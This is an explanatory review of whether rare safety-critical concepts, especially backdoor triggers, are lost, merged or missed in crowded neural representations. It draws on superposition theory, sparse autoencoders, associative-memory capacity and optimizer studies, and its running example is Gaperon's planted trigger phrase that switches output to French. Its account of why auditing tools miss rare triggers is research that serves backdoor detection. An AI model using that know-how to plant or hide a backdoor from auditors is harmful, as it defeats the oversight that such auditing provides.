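# Are rare safety-critical concepts lost or merged in crowded neural representations?

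## What would it mean for a rare concept to be lost, merged or missed?

A neural network turns each input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes its output from them layer by layer. In a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, the activations encode information about the text so far, such as that it is in French or that its code has a bug. A concept here is any property that a person could name and that an input either has or lacks. Models appear to represent far more concepts than their lists have entries, so concepts have to share entries, and each one adds some noise when the others are read.

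This crowding matters for AI safety because some of the concepts people most want to find in a model are rare. A backdoor trigger is an input pattern that switches a model to behaviour it does not otherwise show. Such a trigger, or the details of a specific dangerous skill, may appear in a tiny fraction of the training text. Theories of memory predict that crowding does most harm to weakly stored items, and rare items are often weakly stored. Models, or the tools for reading them, might therefore lose the concepts an auditor needs. But "lost" can describe at least four situations, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

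### How features share space

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) describes Gaperon-8B, an open French-English language model with 8 billion parameters. For each token (a word or a piece of one), the model computes 4,096 numbers, called activations, at each of its 32 layers. The activations at one layer can be pictured as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats a feature as a direction in that space that stands for a concept. If an input has two concepts with strengths *x*₁ and *x*₂ and directions *W*₁ and *W*₂, the activations are the sum *x*₁*W*₁ + *x*₂*W*₂. The best-known evidence that directions stand for concepts comes from word embeddings, the vectors that a model assigns to words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for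 "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen".

At most 4,096 directions can be at right angles to one another in 4,096 dimensions. A model that stores more features than that must use some directions that overlap, which researchers call superposition. The overlap causes interference, where one stored feature adds a false signal to the reading of another.

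Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give a small picture of this with three features in two dimensions. Draw three arrows of length 1 from the centre of a page, 120 degrees apart, and label them A, B and C. To read a feature, measure how far the activation reaches along that feature's arrow (the dot product of the two). Any two of the arrows have a dot product of −1/2, so when A alone is active at strength 1, the readings are 1 for A and −1/2 for each of the others. The network then applies a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and all three readings come out right. Other combinations go less well:

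| Active features | Raw readings (A, B, C) | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| A at 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B at 1 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C at 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| A at 1, B at 0.2 | 0.9, −0.3, −0.6 | 0.9, 0, 0 |

When all three features are active, their arrows cancel, and no readout method can distinguish the result from an empty input. When A is strong and B is faint, B disappears while A is barely affected. Arranging the arrows differently would not help much, because no three arrows of length 1 in a plane can have a smaller total squared overlap than these.

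The arrangement is worthwhile because most features are inactive most of the time. If each of the three is active on one input in a hundred, independently of the others, a given pair will be active together on one input in 10,000, and all three on one in a million. The network can therefore represent a third feature with only rare errors. Real models have thousands of dimensions and can keep any two directions much closer to a right angle, but they also have many more features that can interfere. Elhage and colleagues studied small networks on synthetic data, and they say it is unclear how much carries over to real ones.

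### What a sparse autoencoder is for

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for estimating the directions in a trained model, which, unlike those in the three-arrow picture, are not known in advance. It is a small second network that rebuilds the model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large learned set. A penalty or limit during training keeps the number of active units low. Each unit, together with the direction it adds, is called a latent. The full set of latents is the dictionary, and the number of latents is its width. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token. People name a latent by looking at the texts that activate it. The team found latents this way for the Golden Gate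 Bridge, immunology and security flaws in code.

SAEs are attractive for safety work because nobody has to name the concept first. A linear probe, a linear classifier trained on labelled activations, finds only the concept its labels describe. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accept that SAEs often do worse than such simple methods on concepts known in advance, but argue that the value of SAEs lies in finding concepts nobody had specified. An auditor who suspects a backdoor but does not know its trigger has to search for a concept they cannot specify. Many papers call latents "features", but a latent is only a candidate for a feature of the model and may not match one.

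### Four fates of one trigger phrase

*Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) is useful here because it describes a language model whose makers planted a harmless backdoor in it. After the three Latin words "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", the model switches from English to French. The phrase appeared in 25,600 training samples, each used once among trillions of tokens. A second Latin phrase triggers a switch to German. Suppose an auditor looks inside the model for the phrase that triggers French and finds nothing. What might have happened?

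The model may never have learned the concept. In that case, even after training on the samples, it has no direction in its activations that responds to the three words as a unit. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, may have found such a case in Apertus, another open model family, whose training data included 50 conversations with a German-response trigger, repeated twice. In preliminary tests, the released models did not respond to the trigger reliably, and the team thinks the small number of examples is a plausible reason. However, a model could recognise a phrase without acting on it, so a failed trigger shows only that the behaviour is missing.

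The model may instead have learned the phrase weakly. In the three-arrow picture, the trigger would then be feature B, with an arrow a fifth as long as the others. When only B is active, its reading is 0.2, which is weak but correct. When A is also active, the reading drops to −0.3 and the ReLU sets it to zero, as in the last row of the table. Such a trigger would work on some prompts and fail on others. The smallest Gaperon model, with 1.5 billion parameters, switches to French on 91.2% of triggered texts, compared with 98.9% for the 8-billion model and 99.3% for the largest. Weak storage in the smallest model could explain its lower rate, but so could a fault anywhere later in the computation.

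A merged concept shares its direction with another concept. If the phrase had merged with "Latin motto", a reading along that direction could not distinguish the trigger from the inscription on a university crest. Gaperon shows some evidence of partial sharing. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) ranked the model's attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, first by their role in the trigger and then by their role in ordinary output language. Depending on the model and the language, three to six of the top ten heads appeared in both rankings. Sharing heads is a weaker form of overlap than sharing a direction, because one head can write many different directions.

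One of the dictionaries that Antoun and colleagues trained on Gaperon, with 32,768 latents, appears to merge two concepts fully. The same latent was the best detector for both the French and the German phrase, with an F1 score of about 0.999 on each. F1 reaches 1 when a detector catches every case and raises no false alarms. The model still switches to French after one phrase and to German after the other, each time on more than 98% of texts. The model therefore retains a difference that this latent does not capture, so concepts that are merged in a dictionary can still be separate in the model.

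A missed concept is one that the model has but the dictionary has no latent for. Templeton and colleagues found that Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked, but their largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them. The dictionary may still have been able to reconstruct the others, because several broader latents together can pick out a specific thing. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" are enough to identify New York City. But an auditor scanning a list of latents for a suspicious entry would not find one. The trigger phrase could be missed in the same way if it were spread over latents for Latin, rare words and capital letters.

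Probes can miss a concept too. Kulumba and colleagues trained probes to tell French from English at each layer of Gaperon-8B and ran them on triggered text. The probes classified the text as English through much of the middle and later layers, and the French signal reappeared only near the end. Yet the trigger was active throughout, since corrupting the activations at its last token, at any layer, stopped the switch to French. These probes were trained on ordinary French sentences, so they failed to detect French, not the trigger itself. A probe trained on the trigger might have done better. Shi and colleagues point out more generally that a poor linear-probe score does not show that a feature is absent. When two sparse features occupy opposite ends of a single dimension, a ReLU reader recovers both almost perfectly, while the best linear reader never explains more than half of the variance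 of either.

### Rare in which data?

Like "lost", "rare" needs a careful definition, because a concept can be rare in any of three different bodies of data. Rarity in the model's training data limits what the model can learn. Godey and colleagues report that the trigger made up 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ per cent of the tokens for the 8-billion-parameter model, or about one in four million, but the model still learned it.

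A concept can also be rare in the data used to train the dictionary, and researchers can vary this rarity without changing the model. Antoun and colleagues trained dictionaries on Gaperon-8B with the trigger phrases in none, about 0.02% or about 1% of the data. At layer 26, the best F1 for the French phrase was 0.17, 0.30 and 0.87 respectively. The model was the same each time, so the low scores cannot mean that it had lost the phrase. At layer 15, the scores were 0.82, 0.95 and 1.00, so even a dictionary trained without the phrase had a latent that picked it out fairly well. Rarity in the dictionary's data therefore makes a concept harder to detect, but how much harder depends on the layer.

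Most studies do not separate a concept's rarity in the model's training data from its rarity in the dictionary's training data. Templeton and colleagues found that chemical elements mentioned frequently in text nearly always had a latent, while seldom-mentioned ones did not. But their dictionaries were trained on a mixture similar to the model's pretraining data, so they could not tell which rarity was responsible. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, a 2026 paper, describes a dictionary trained on bird photographs that failed to match the concept "purple underparts", and attributes this to the small number of examples in the data. It does not establish how well the image model itself represented the concept.

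A concept can also be rare in deployment, meaning that it seldom comes up when people use or test the model. This doesn't change what the model has already stored, but it determines whether anyone sees the concept at work. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that standard evaluation sets may not contain a backdoor's trigger, in which case routine testing won't reveal the backdoor. The frequency can also change suddenly, since a phrase that no user has typed for a year can appear in every request when an attacker starts using it.

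For the two kinds of training data, there is a common rule of thumb about how rare the rare items are. Language has a long tail, a great many items that each occur very seldom, and Zipf's law describes its shape: the item of frequency rank *i* occurs in proportion to 1/*i*. The law bears the name of the linguist George Kingsley Zipf, who described the pattern in the 1930s, though *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (2026) traces it back to a 1916 publication by Estoup. If the commonest item occurs a million times, the law gives:

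| Rank | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrences | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 1 |

With a million items, the ten most common account for about a fifth of all occurrences. The rarest 900,000 account for about 16%, and none of them occurs more than ten times. Real text follows the curve only roughly. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) treats the law as a stylised fact, with frequency inversely proportional to rank raised to a power near 1. The law describes words, and extending it to concepts is a reasonable guess that Templeton and colleagues offer as speculation. The curve can't predict how often a planted trigger occurs, because whoever plants it chooses the number of copies.

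### From the model to the tool, and back

Capacity theory is about what a network can store. It bears on whether the model learns the trigger phrase, how strong a direction the phrase gets, and whether the phrase shares that direction with something else. Work on dictionaries is about whether a tool has a latent for what the model stores. Rare safety-critical concepts may be lost or merged in the model, in the tool or in both, and a result about one needs further argument before it supports a conclusion about the other.

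To infer from a missing latent that the model lacks a concept, one has to show that the dictionary would have found the concept if it were there. The London boroughs example shows how easily this inference can fail. To infer from crowding in the model that the tools will miss a concept, one has to show that crowded features are harder for a dictionary to pick up, perhaps because a crowded feature's vector is so short that leaving it out barely increases the reconstruction error. A dictionary can also miss a trigger that the model stores well if that trigger was very rare in the dictionary's own training data.

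## What does the capacity theory of associative memories predict for rare items?

A network can lose a rare item before any tool tries to read it. The theory of associative memory describes how this could happen in a very simple case, a single matrix that stores many input-output pairs on top of one another. *Scaling Laws for Associative Memories* (Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti, 2023) uses such a matrix to model the inner layers of a language model, because earlier experiments found that some of those layers look up outputs from inputs in much the same way. The theory predicts that weakly stored items are more likely to be lost, but whether those are also the rare items depends on how strongly training stores each one.

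### Storing pairs on top of one another

Each input *x* has a vector *e*ₓ and each output *y* has a vector *u*ᵧ, all with *d* entries and length 1. The pair "trigger phrase → French" is stored as the outer product *u eᵀ*, where *e* is the vector for the trigger phrase and *u* is the vector for French. This is a *d* × *d* grid of numbers, and the entry in row *i* and column *j* is the *i*-th entry of *u* times the *j*-th entry of *e*. Multiplying the grid by *e* gives back *u*, because the result is *u* times the dot product of *e* with itself, which is 1. Multiplying it by any other input vector gives *u* scaled down by the dot product of that vector with *e*.

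A memory for many pairs is the sum of their grids, each with its own strength *q*(*x*):

*W* = Σ *q*(*x*) *u*_f(x) *e*_xᵀ

Here *f*(*x*) is the right output for *x*. To recall it, multiply *W* by *e*ₓ, take the dot product of the result with every output vector, and choose the output with the highest score. The score of an output *y* is

*u*_y · *W e*_x = *q*(*x*) (*u*_y · *u*_f(x)) + Σ_{x′≠x} *q*(*x*′) (*u*_y · *u*_f(x′)) (*e*_x′ · *e*_x)

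When *y* is the right output, the first term is *q*(*x*), the signal. The sum over the other stored pairs is the interference.

Suppose all the vectors point in random directions. The dot product of two vectors is then typically about 1/√*d* in size, with either sign, or about 0.01 when *d* is 10,000. Suppose also that the memory stores "ordinary prompt → English" at strength 1 and the trigger pair at strength 0.05. When the trigger phrase comes in, French scores about 0.05 and English only about 0.01, so the memory returns French. If the trigger pair has a strength of 0.005 instead, the memory will often return English. In both cases the memory still returns English for the ordinary prompt, because the trigger pair changes the scores there by at most about 0.0005.

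With many pairs, the interference terms have random signs, so their squares add up. A wrong output *y* collects *q*(*x*′)²/*d* from each pair that has *y* as its output. It collects only *q*(*x*′)²/*d*² from each of the others, because those terms contain two small dot products instead of one. If the smaller contributions are negligible, the memory recalls *x* only when

*q*(*x*)² > *Q*/*d*

where *Q* is the largest total of *q*(*x*′)² over the pairs that share an output. The strength of an item therefore has to exceed a floor of about √(*Q*/*d*), which the other items set. For random vectors, Cabannes and colleagues proved that the expected error rate is, up to constants and logarithms, the total frequency of the items below this floor. Frequency does not enter the condition for recall at all. It determines only how much each failure adds to the average error.

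### When all items have the same strength

The classical capacity results apply to networks that store every item with the same strength. A Hopfield network (John Hopfield, 1982) has *N* units that each take the value +1 or −1, and it stores patterns so that it can recover them from damaged copies. Amit and colleagues calculated in 1985 that the network can hold about 0.14*N* patterns, according to *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard, 2026).

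With *p* patterns stored in a network of *N* units, each unit receives a signal of 1 and noise of about √(*p*/*N*) from interference between patterns. At *p* = 0.14*N* the noise is about 0.37, enough to push roughly four units in a thousand to the wrong value at the first step. Beyond that load, these errors cause more errors, and the network no longer settles near any stored pattern.

The matrix *W* behaves similarly when every item has a strength of 1. Cabannes and colleagues simulated a memory for 100 items and found that the error stayed high while *d* was below 100, then fell quickly towards zero. Either all the items are above the floor or none are, so a rare item is at no special disadvantage.

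### Two ways to store a long tail

Rare items fare worse than common ones only if the strengths are unequal. Cabannes and colleagues assume that frequencies follow Zipf's law with exponent α, and the results below are for α > 1. They compare several ways of setting the strengths.

The simplest scheme makes each item's strength equal to its frequency. If the most common item has a strength of 1, it alone creates a noise floor of about 1/√*d*. The item of rank *i* has a strength of *i*^−α, which exceeds this floor only if *i* is below about *d*^(1/2α). Items beyond rank *P* make up about *P*^−(α−1) of all occurrences, so setting *P* to this cutoff gives an error rate of about *d*^(−(α−1)/2α).

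Another choice is to give the *d* most common items equal strength and all other items none. The error rate is then about *d*^−(α−1). With *d* = 10,000 and α = 2, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the results are:

| Strength of each item | Items recalled | Occurrences missed |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to its frequency | 10 | 10% |
| Square root of its frequency | 100 | 1% |
| Equal for the top 10,000, zero for the rest | 10,000 | 0.01% |

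The logarithm matters somewhat in the last row. The best cut-off is closer to *d*/log *d*, which would be about 1,100 items.

The number of items recalled varies a thousandfold across the rows, even though the items and the matrix size are the same in each. Under this distribution, an item as rare as the Gaperon trigger (about one in four million) would rank about 1,600th. It would be about 25,000 times too weak to recall if each item's strength equalled its frequency, but if all items had equal strength, it would be near the cut-off and might be recalled.

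Both methods do much worse on real text, where the exponent α is closer to 1. At α = 1.1, setting strength equal to frequency preserves about 66 items and misses about two thirds of all occurrences. Giving the top 10,000 items equal strength still misses about 40% of occurrences, because so much of the data lies in the tail.

Cabannes and colleagues also proved that no choice of strengths can guarantee an error rate that falls faster than *d*^−(α−1), whatever outputs the items have. Equal strengths with a cut-off come within a logarithmic factor of this limit. The best memory in their setting therefore gives no strength to items past the cut-off, because storing them would raise the floor for all the others. A rare item can thus fail either because it is stored too weakly or because it is left out to protect more frequent items.

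A memory also fails on pairs that never appeared in its training data. After *T* observations, unseen items add about *T*^−(1−1/α) to the error. In the example with α = 2, it takes about 100 million observations to reduce this added error to 0.01%, the level due to the matrix's limited size. With less data, a larger matrix would hardly help.

### The exact thresholds of 2026

Two groups have since worked out exactly how many pairs a matrix can store when all pairs count equally. Giorlandino and colleagues used methods from statistical physics on a simplified version of the problem, in which each input competes against its own separate set of outputs. They found that a matrix can't store all *p* pairs when *p* log *p*/*d*² exceeds 1/2. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026) proved the same threshold for the original problem in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*. They showed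 that a matrix that recalls every pair almost certainly exists below the threshold and almost certainly doesn't exist above it.

With *p* pairs of equal strength, each wrong output gets a random score of typical size √*p*/*d*. The largest of *p* such scores is about √(2 log *p*) times bigger. Setting this largest score equal to the signal, which is 1, gives the threshold *d*² = 2*p* log *p*. The threshold is about 3.3 million pairs for *d* = 10,000 and about 630,000 for *d* = 4,096, as in Gaperon-8B.

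These numbers are far above the 10,000 items in the table because the two settings assign inputs to outputs differently. In Cabannes and colleagues' setting, many inputs share a few outputs, so each wrong output collects interference from a large share of the pairs. In the 2026 results, every input has its own output, and nearly all the interference is multiplied by two small dot products. A backdoor trigger that has to overcome the default of continuing in English may be closer to the case with few outputs.

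A plain sum of outer products cannot reach the threshold. Barnfield and colleagues show that it needs *d*² to be above 8*p* log *p*, which at *d* = 10,000 allows about 900,000 pairs. At a higher load, most pairs would survive but a few would fail. Their proof reserves a small block of coordinates to strengthen only the pairs whose scores are too low. Giorlandino and colleagues similarly found that in matrices optimised by training, the correct scores sit just above the level of the strongest competitor. Strength beyond that level is wasted, so a memory near its limit works best when that strength goes to the weakest pairs.

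These theorems assume random Gaussian vectors and become exact only as *d* and *p* grow without limit. They describe the best possible matrix, which training may not find. However, at moderate sizes, matrices that Giorlandino and colleagues trained with a standard optimiser stored slightly more than the formula predicts. A matrix with limited rank stores less. At a quarter of full rank, the threshold in the simplified version falls from 0.50 to about 0.31.

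The thresholds also assume that the right output must score higher than every other output. Barnfield and colleagues studied a weaker requirement, that it rank near the top. Their formula implies that a matrix with *d* = 10,000 could place the right output in the top 1% for almost all of about 12 million pairs. The top 1% would still contain about 120,000 candidates, so this would be poor recall by itself. But it means that the matrix can fail to return a pair's output and still hold some information about it that later layers might use.

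### What training stores

In a real network, the strengths come from training. An optimiser is the rule that converts the gradient, which describes how the error changes with each weight, into a weight update. At the start of training, plain gradient descent's step on *W* is close to Σ *p*(*x*) *u*_f(x) *e*_xᵀ, where *p*(*x*) is the frequency of *x*. A single step on a very large batch therefore makes each item's strength equal to its frequency, the choice that did worst in the table.

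Further steps reduce the imbalance, because a pair that the memory already recalls well gains little from another example. Cabannes and colleagues approximate this for a memory with spare capacity. Each time a pair appears, its strength *q* rises by γ/(1 + *e*^q/*M*), where γ is the step size and *M* is the number of outputs. With γ = 1 and *M* = 5, a pair that appears 10 times reaches a strength of about 3.6, and one that appears 1,000 times reaches about 8.5, which is less than two and a half times as strong.

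Larger steps even out the strengths further, but in a crowded matrix they can overwrite pairs stored earlier. Small steps damage old pairs less but need many examples to store a new one. A rare pair could therefore fail to build up, or could be overwritten before it next appears.

### Why Muon favours the tail

Developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's update according to that weight's recent gradients. Theorists often simplify Adam to a rule that keeps only the sign of each entry in the gradient. Muon, a newer optimiser, treats the update to a weight matrix as a whole. It uses the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of outer products of mutually perpendicular vectors, where each product has a strength called a singular value. Muon sets all of these strengths to 1.

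If the stored pairs have perpendicular vectors, the gradient's singular values are essentially the pairs' frequencies. Muon makes these values equal, so it adds rare pairs to the memory as strongly as common ones.

The sign rule can do the same, but only for some choices of vectors. Suppose there are two pairs in two dimensions, with frequencies 0.9 and 0.1, and each pair uses the same vector for its input and output. For simplicity, this example ignores the part of the gradient that lowers the scores of wrong outputs. If the vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the matrix to learn has 0.9 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Muon and the sign rule both change the two diagonal entries to 1.

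Rotating the vectors by 45 degrees, to (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, gives a matrix with 0.5 in both diagonal entries and 0.4 in the other two. All four are positive, so the sign rule turns each into 1. The result is twice the outer product of the common pair, so the rare pair gets no strength. Muon still stores both pairs at a strength of 1.

In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether this matters in a transformer, the standard design for language models. They trained a 160-million-parameter model on questions about more than 200,000 invented people, whose frequencies in the training data followed a power law. For common people, the optimizers Muon, Adam and plain gradient descent with momentum all reached nearly perfect accuracy. For rare people, Adam did better than gradient descent, and Muon did substantially better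 than Adam.

The benefit came mostly from the parts of the model that earlier research had identified as associative memories: the feed-forward layers and the value and output matrices of attention. When the team used Muon only there and Adam elsewhere, rare people still gained a lot. Using Muon only on the query and key matrices, which determine where attention looks, helped little. The same pattern appeared on ordinary web text, measured by validation loss (lower is better):

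| Where the model used Muon | Loss after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (Adam throughout) | 3.924 |
| Query and key matrices only | 3.893 |
| Value, output and feed-forward matrices only | 3.586 |
| All attention and feed-forward matrices | 3.565 |

Wang and colleagues also proved a result for a one-layer memory with two groups of items, one more frequent than the other. Under Muon, once the best-learned item has a probability of 1 − ε, the worst-learned item has almost the same probability. Under gradient descent, the worst item's probability can shrink towards zero as the number of items grows. Under the sign version of Adam, as in the two-pair example, the choice of vectors determines whether learning is balanced or some items are learned much less well than others.

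Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon in Associative Memory Learning*, studied training in a similar memory. With gradient descent, an item's loss after time *t* is roughly proportional to 1/(*p*(*x*)*t*), so an item a thousand times rarer needs a thousand times as long to reach the same loss. With Muon, all items improve at nearly the same exponential rate.

Both proofs assume the vectors are exactly perpendicular, which is a serious limitation here because a memory with only perpendicular vectors is never crowded. Wang and colleagues support the assumption by measuring vectors for 3,000 facts in Llama 3 8B, an open language model, and finding average angles close to 90 degrees. But random vectors in thousands of dimensions also have angles close to 90 degrees, and they interfere with each other once there are enough of them.

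### Muon in a crowded memory

*Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* (Kim, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the crowded case, in which items are random vectors that outnumber the dimensions *d*, and their frequencies follow a Zipf distribution with exponent α. One step of gradient descent recovers about the *d*^(1/(2α)) most common items, while one step of Muon recovers about *d*^(1+1/(2α)). With *d* = 10,000 and α = 2, these formulas give 10 and 100,000 items, although they leave out logarithmic factors that are large at this size. In simulations with 100,000 items, the number recovered grew with *d* in agreement with the predictions.

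Muon's advantage over gradient descent shrinks during training. Under a simplified model of repeated steps, gradient descent has stored about 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 items after its second, third, fourth and fifth steps. The last figure matches Muon's after one step, and from that level both improve according to the same formula, approaching a limit of about *d*² items, again ignoring logarithms. In this model, a rare item that gradient descent has not yet stored may only need more training. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) similarly describes earlier experiments in which methods of this kind helped minority groups mainly early in training.

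Muon also cannot store items that are missing from its data. If a batch contains *B* examples, items with frequencies well below 1/*B* will probably not appear in it. With α = 2 and a batch of a million examples, a single step can store only about the 1,000 most common items. Storing 100,000 would take a batch of about 10 billion. Kim and colleagues compare Muon with gradient descent, not Adam, so their theorem does not show how much a crowded memory loses under Adam.

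*Why Muon Outperforms Adam* (2026) compares the two optimisers on small language models trained on artificial text with three levels of imbalance. As the data became less balanced, the optimisers differed more in sharpness, a measure of how strongly the loss curves along the direction of an update. This fits the idea that imbalance affects Muon and Adam differently, but it does not measure recall of rare items.

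Parts of a fact can be rare even when all the facts are equally common. In *Muon Learns Facts Better*, Li, Di and colleagues (2026) studied facts made of a subject and a relation, such as France and "capital". With 64 subjects, 16 relations and all facts equally frequent, each subject appears a quarter as often as each relation. Gradient descent took about twice as long to learn the subject part as the relation part, whereas an idealised Muon learned both at about the same time. Li, Di and colleagues also caution that more balanced learning is not always better, citing other experiments in which Muon sometimes failed to find structure that several tasks shared, or came to rely on misleading cues.

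### From stored pairs to concepts

For a concept such as "this code contains a backdoor", the theory predicts a missing response more directly than a missing feature. An item in the theory is an input-output pair, and its input vector exists whether or not the matrix responds to it. If the matrix drops "trigger phrase → French", the trigger's vector still reaches the matrix, where a probe or another part of the network could read it. The feature itself would be missing only if an earlier layer had to produce it as an output and failed.

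The results also assume random, fixed vectors, but a real network learns its vectors. Cabannes and colleagues show that learning them can remove the limit on capacity. If *W* leaves every vector unchanged and each input has the same vector as its correct output, recall is perfect for any number of inputs. In one experiment with five possible outputs, learned vectors with two dimensions were enough to recall the correct output for all 100 inputs.

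That solution is a problem for anyone looking for rare concepts, because in its ideal form all 20 inputs with the same output have the same vector, and nothing downstream can distinguish them. The network avoids interference by merging concepts, which is safe only where the task never requires telling them apart. Cabannes and colleagues consider the arrangement unrealistic when several parts of a model need different outputs from the same inputs. A trigger that changes the model's behaviour must be represented somewhat differently from ordinary text, but two triggers with the same effect might not have to be represented differently from each other.

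The assumption that items are independent is also doubtful. Related concepts often have related vectors, and a rare concept may have a much more common neighbour. In the example with *d* = 10,000, a random competitor of strength 1 adds interference of about 0.01. If the competitor's input vector instead has a dot product of 0.3 with the rare item's, the interference is 0.3, and the rare item must be about 30 times stronger to be recalled than it would against a random competitor. But if the two items have the same output, the overlap helps recall. The theory also assumes that inputs are presented one at a time, so it leaves out interference between features that are active together, as in the three-arrow picture.

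These memories are optimal only if the goal is a low average error. An item with a frequency of one in four million can add at most one in four million to that average, however harmful the mistake. Language models train on a different measure, cross-entropy, which penalises a very low probability for the right answer more heavily than a moderately low one. This gives rare items somewhat more weight, but each item still counts in proportion to its frequency. If the goal were to minimise expected harm, the best memory would keep the items for which frequency times the harm of a mistake is highest. It might then store a trigger that appears once in four million tokens and drop a common fact that is harmless to get wrong.

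## Do rare features vanish or overlap when a network runs short of dimensions?

The memories in the last section had fixed vectors, so they could fail to respond to a rare item but could not remove its vector. A network that learns its own directions can give a rare feature no direction, or one that overlaps heavily with others. The difference matters to an auditor because a good enough reader can often separate overlapping features but cannot detect a feature that has no direction.

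### The toy model

Most research on this question uses a toy model that Elhage and colleagues introduced. Its input *x* is a list of *n* numbers, one per feature, most of them zero. A matrix *W* compresses the input into a shorter list *Wx* of *m* numbers, and the network then approximates the input as ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*). Column *i* of *W* is the direction for feature *i*. The network has kept the feature if the column's length is near 1 and dropped it if the length is near 0. The entries of *b*, the biases, are usually negative for the features a crowded network keeps. Negative biases lower those features' values before the ReLU sets any negative values to zero, which removes weak interference but also faint signals.

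Training adjusts *W* and *b* to minimise the average squared difference between input and output. Suppose feature *i* is active on a fraction *p*ᵢ of inputs, with a strength anywhere between 0 and 2. Dropping it adds an error equal to its variance, which is about 4/3 × *p*ᵢ when *p*ᵢ is small. Keeping it adds no error if it has its own dimension, but otherwise it must share with other features, which causes interference.

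Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, consider the opposite pair from the first section, in which a new feature B takes the free end of a dimension that already holds a feature A. Errors arise only when both are active, and they then average 4/3. If the two features are independent, sharing costs 4/3 × *p*_A × *p*_B. Per million inputs, the squared errors are:

| B is active on | A is active on | Error from dropping B | Error from sharing |
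|---|---|---|---|
| 1 input in 100 | 1 in 100 | 13,200 | 133 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 133 | 1.3 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2 | 133 | 67 |

B is a hundred times rarer in the second row than in the first, so dropping it adds a hundredth as much to the average loss, but it also collides with A a hundredth as often. In both rows, sharing a dimension adds about 1% as much loss as dropping B. This ratio depends on how common A is, so storing a rare feature opposite another rare one adds the least loss.

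Elhage and colleagues saw such pairs form in a network with 20 features and five dimensions. All the features were equally frequent, but errors on some counted for more in the loss. When features were active most of the time, the network kept the five most important and dropped the other fifteen. As features became sparser, the network kept more of them, and the less important ones were the first to overlap. Without the ReLU, the network never kept more than five.

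A network with *m* dimensions can store at most 2*m* features as opposite pairs. Storing more adds some noise when the features are read, and experiments differ on whether the network then drops the rare features or makes them overlap.

### Weak and strong superposition

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) produced both outcomes in toy networks by changing weight decay, a common training rule that shrinks a network's weights slightly at every step. With enough weight decay, the networks showed what the team calls weak superposition: roughly the *m* most frequent features had vectors of length near 1, and the rare ones had vectors of almost no length. This is probably because weight decay shrinks every vector, while a rare feature seldom appears in the data for training to lengthen its vector again. When the team reversed the rule so that it pulled every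 vector towards length 1, the networks showed strong superposition, in which all *n* features were kept but overlapped.

Extra width helps much more under strong superposition than under weak. Suppose the *i*-th most common feature occurs with frequency proportional to *i*^−α, and let *m* be the width. Under weak superposition, nearly all the loss comes from dropped features. For α above 1, it falls as *m*^−(α−1), the same exponent as for the best associative memory in the last section, so at α = 1.2 doubling the width cuts the loss by only 13%. Under strong superposition, the loss comes from overlaps and falls roughly as 1/*m* for α up to about 1.5, so doubling the width halves it. For larger α, the exponent is closer to 2(α − 1). Liu and colleagues fitted this last rule to their results and did not derive it.

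Even in strong superposition, rare features are represented less well than common ones. The most frequent features had vectors longer than 1, and their overlaps with one another were about 1/√*m*, close to the geometric minimum. About *m*²/2 of the *n* features were in this group, which Liu and colleagues call strongly represented. The rarer features had vectors shorter than 1 and larger overlaps. In some networks their mean squared overlap was close to 1 and hardly fell as the width grew, which means that many of them lay along almost the same line. Liu and colleagues interpret this as the network packing its rare features into a small region, where they interfere with one another but not with the common features.

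For a width of 4,096, as in Gaperon-8B, *m*²/2 is about 8.4 million. This figure is an extrapolation, since the largest toy networks had 10,240 features and 1,024 dimensions. It suggests that a very rare concept can still stay out of the crowded region. If concepts follow Zipf's law with an exponent of 1, the concept of rank *i* is active on at most one token in *i*, because the top-ranked concept cannot be active on more than every token. A concept as rare as the Gaperon trigger, at about one token in four million, would then rank no lower than about four millionth, within the top 8.4 million. It could rank below the top 8.4 million if the distribution were flatter or if many more concepts were active than the law allows for.

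### Which regime are language models in?

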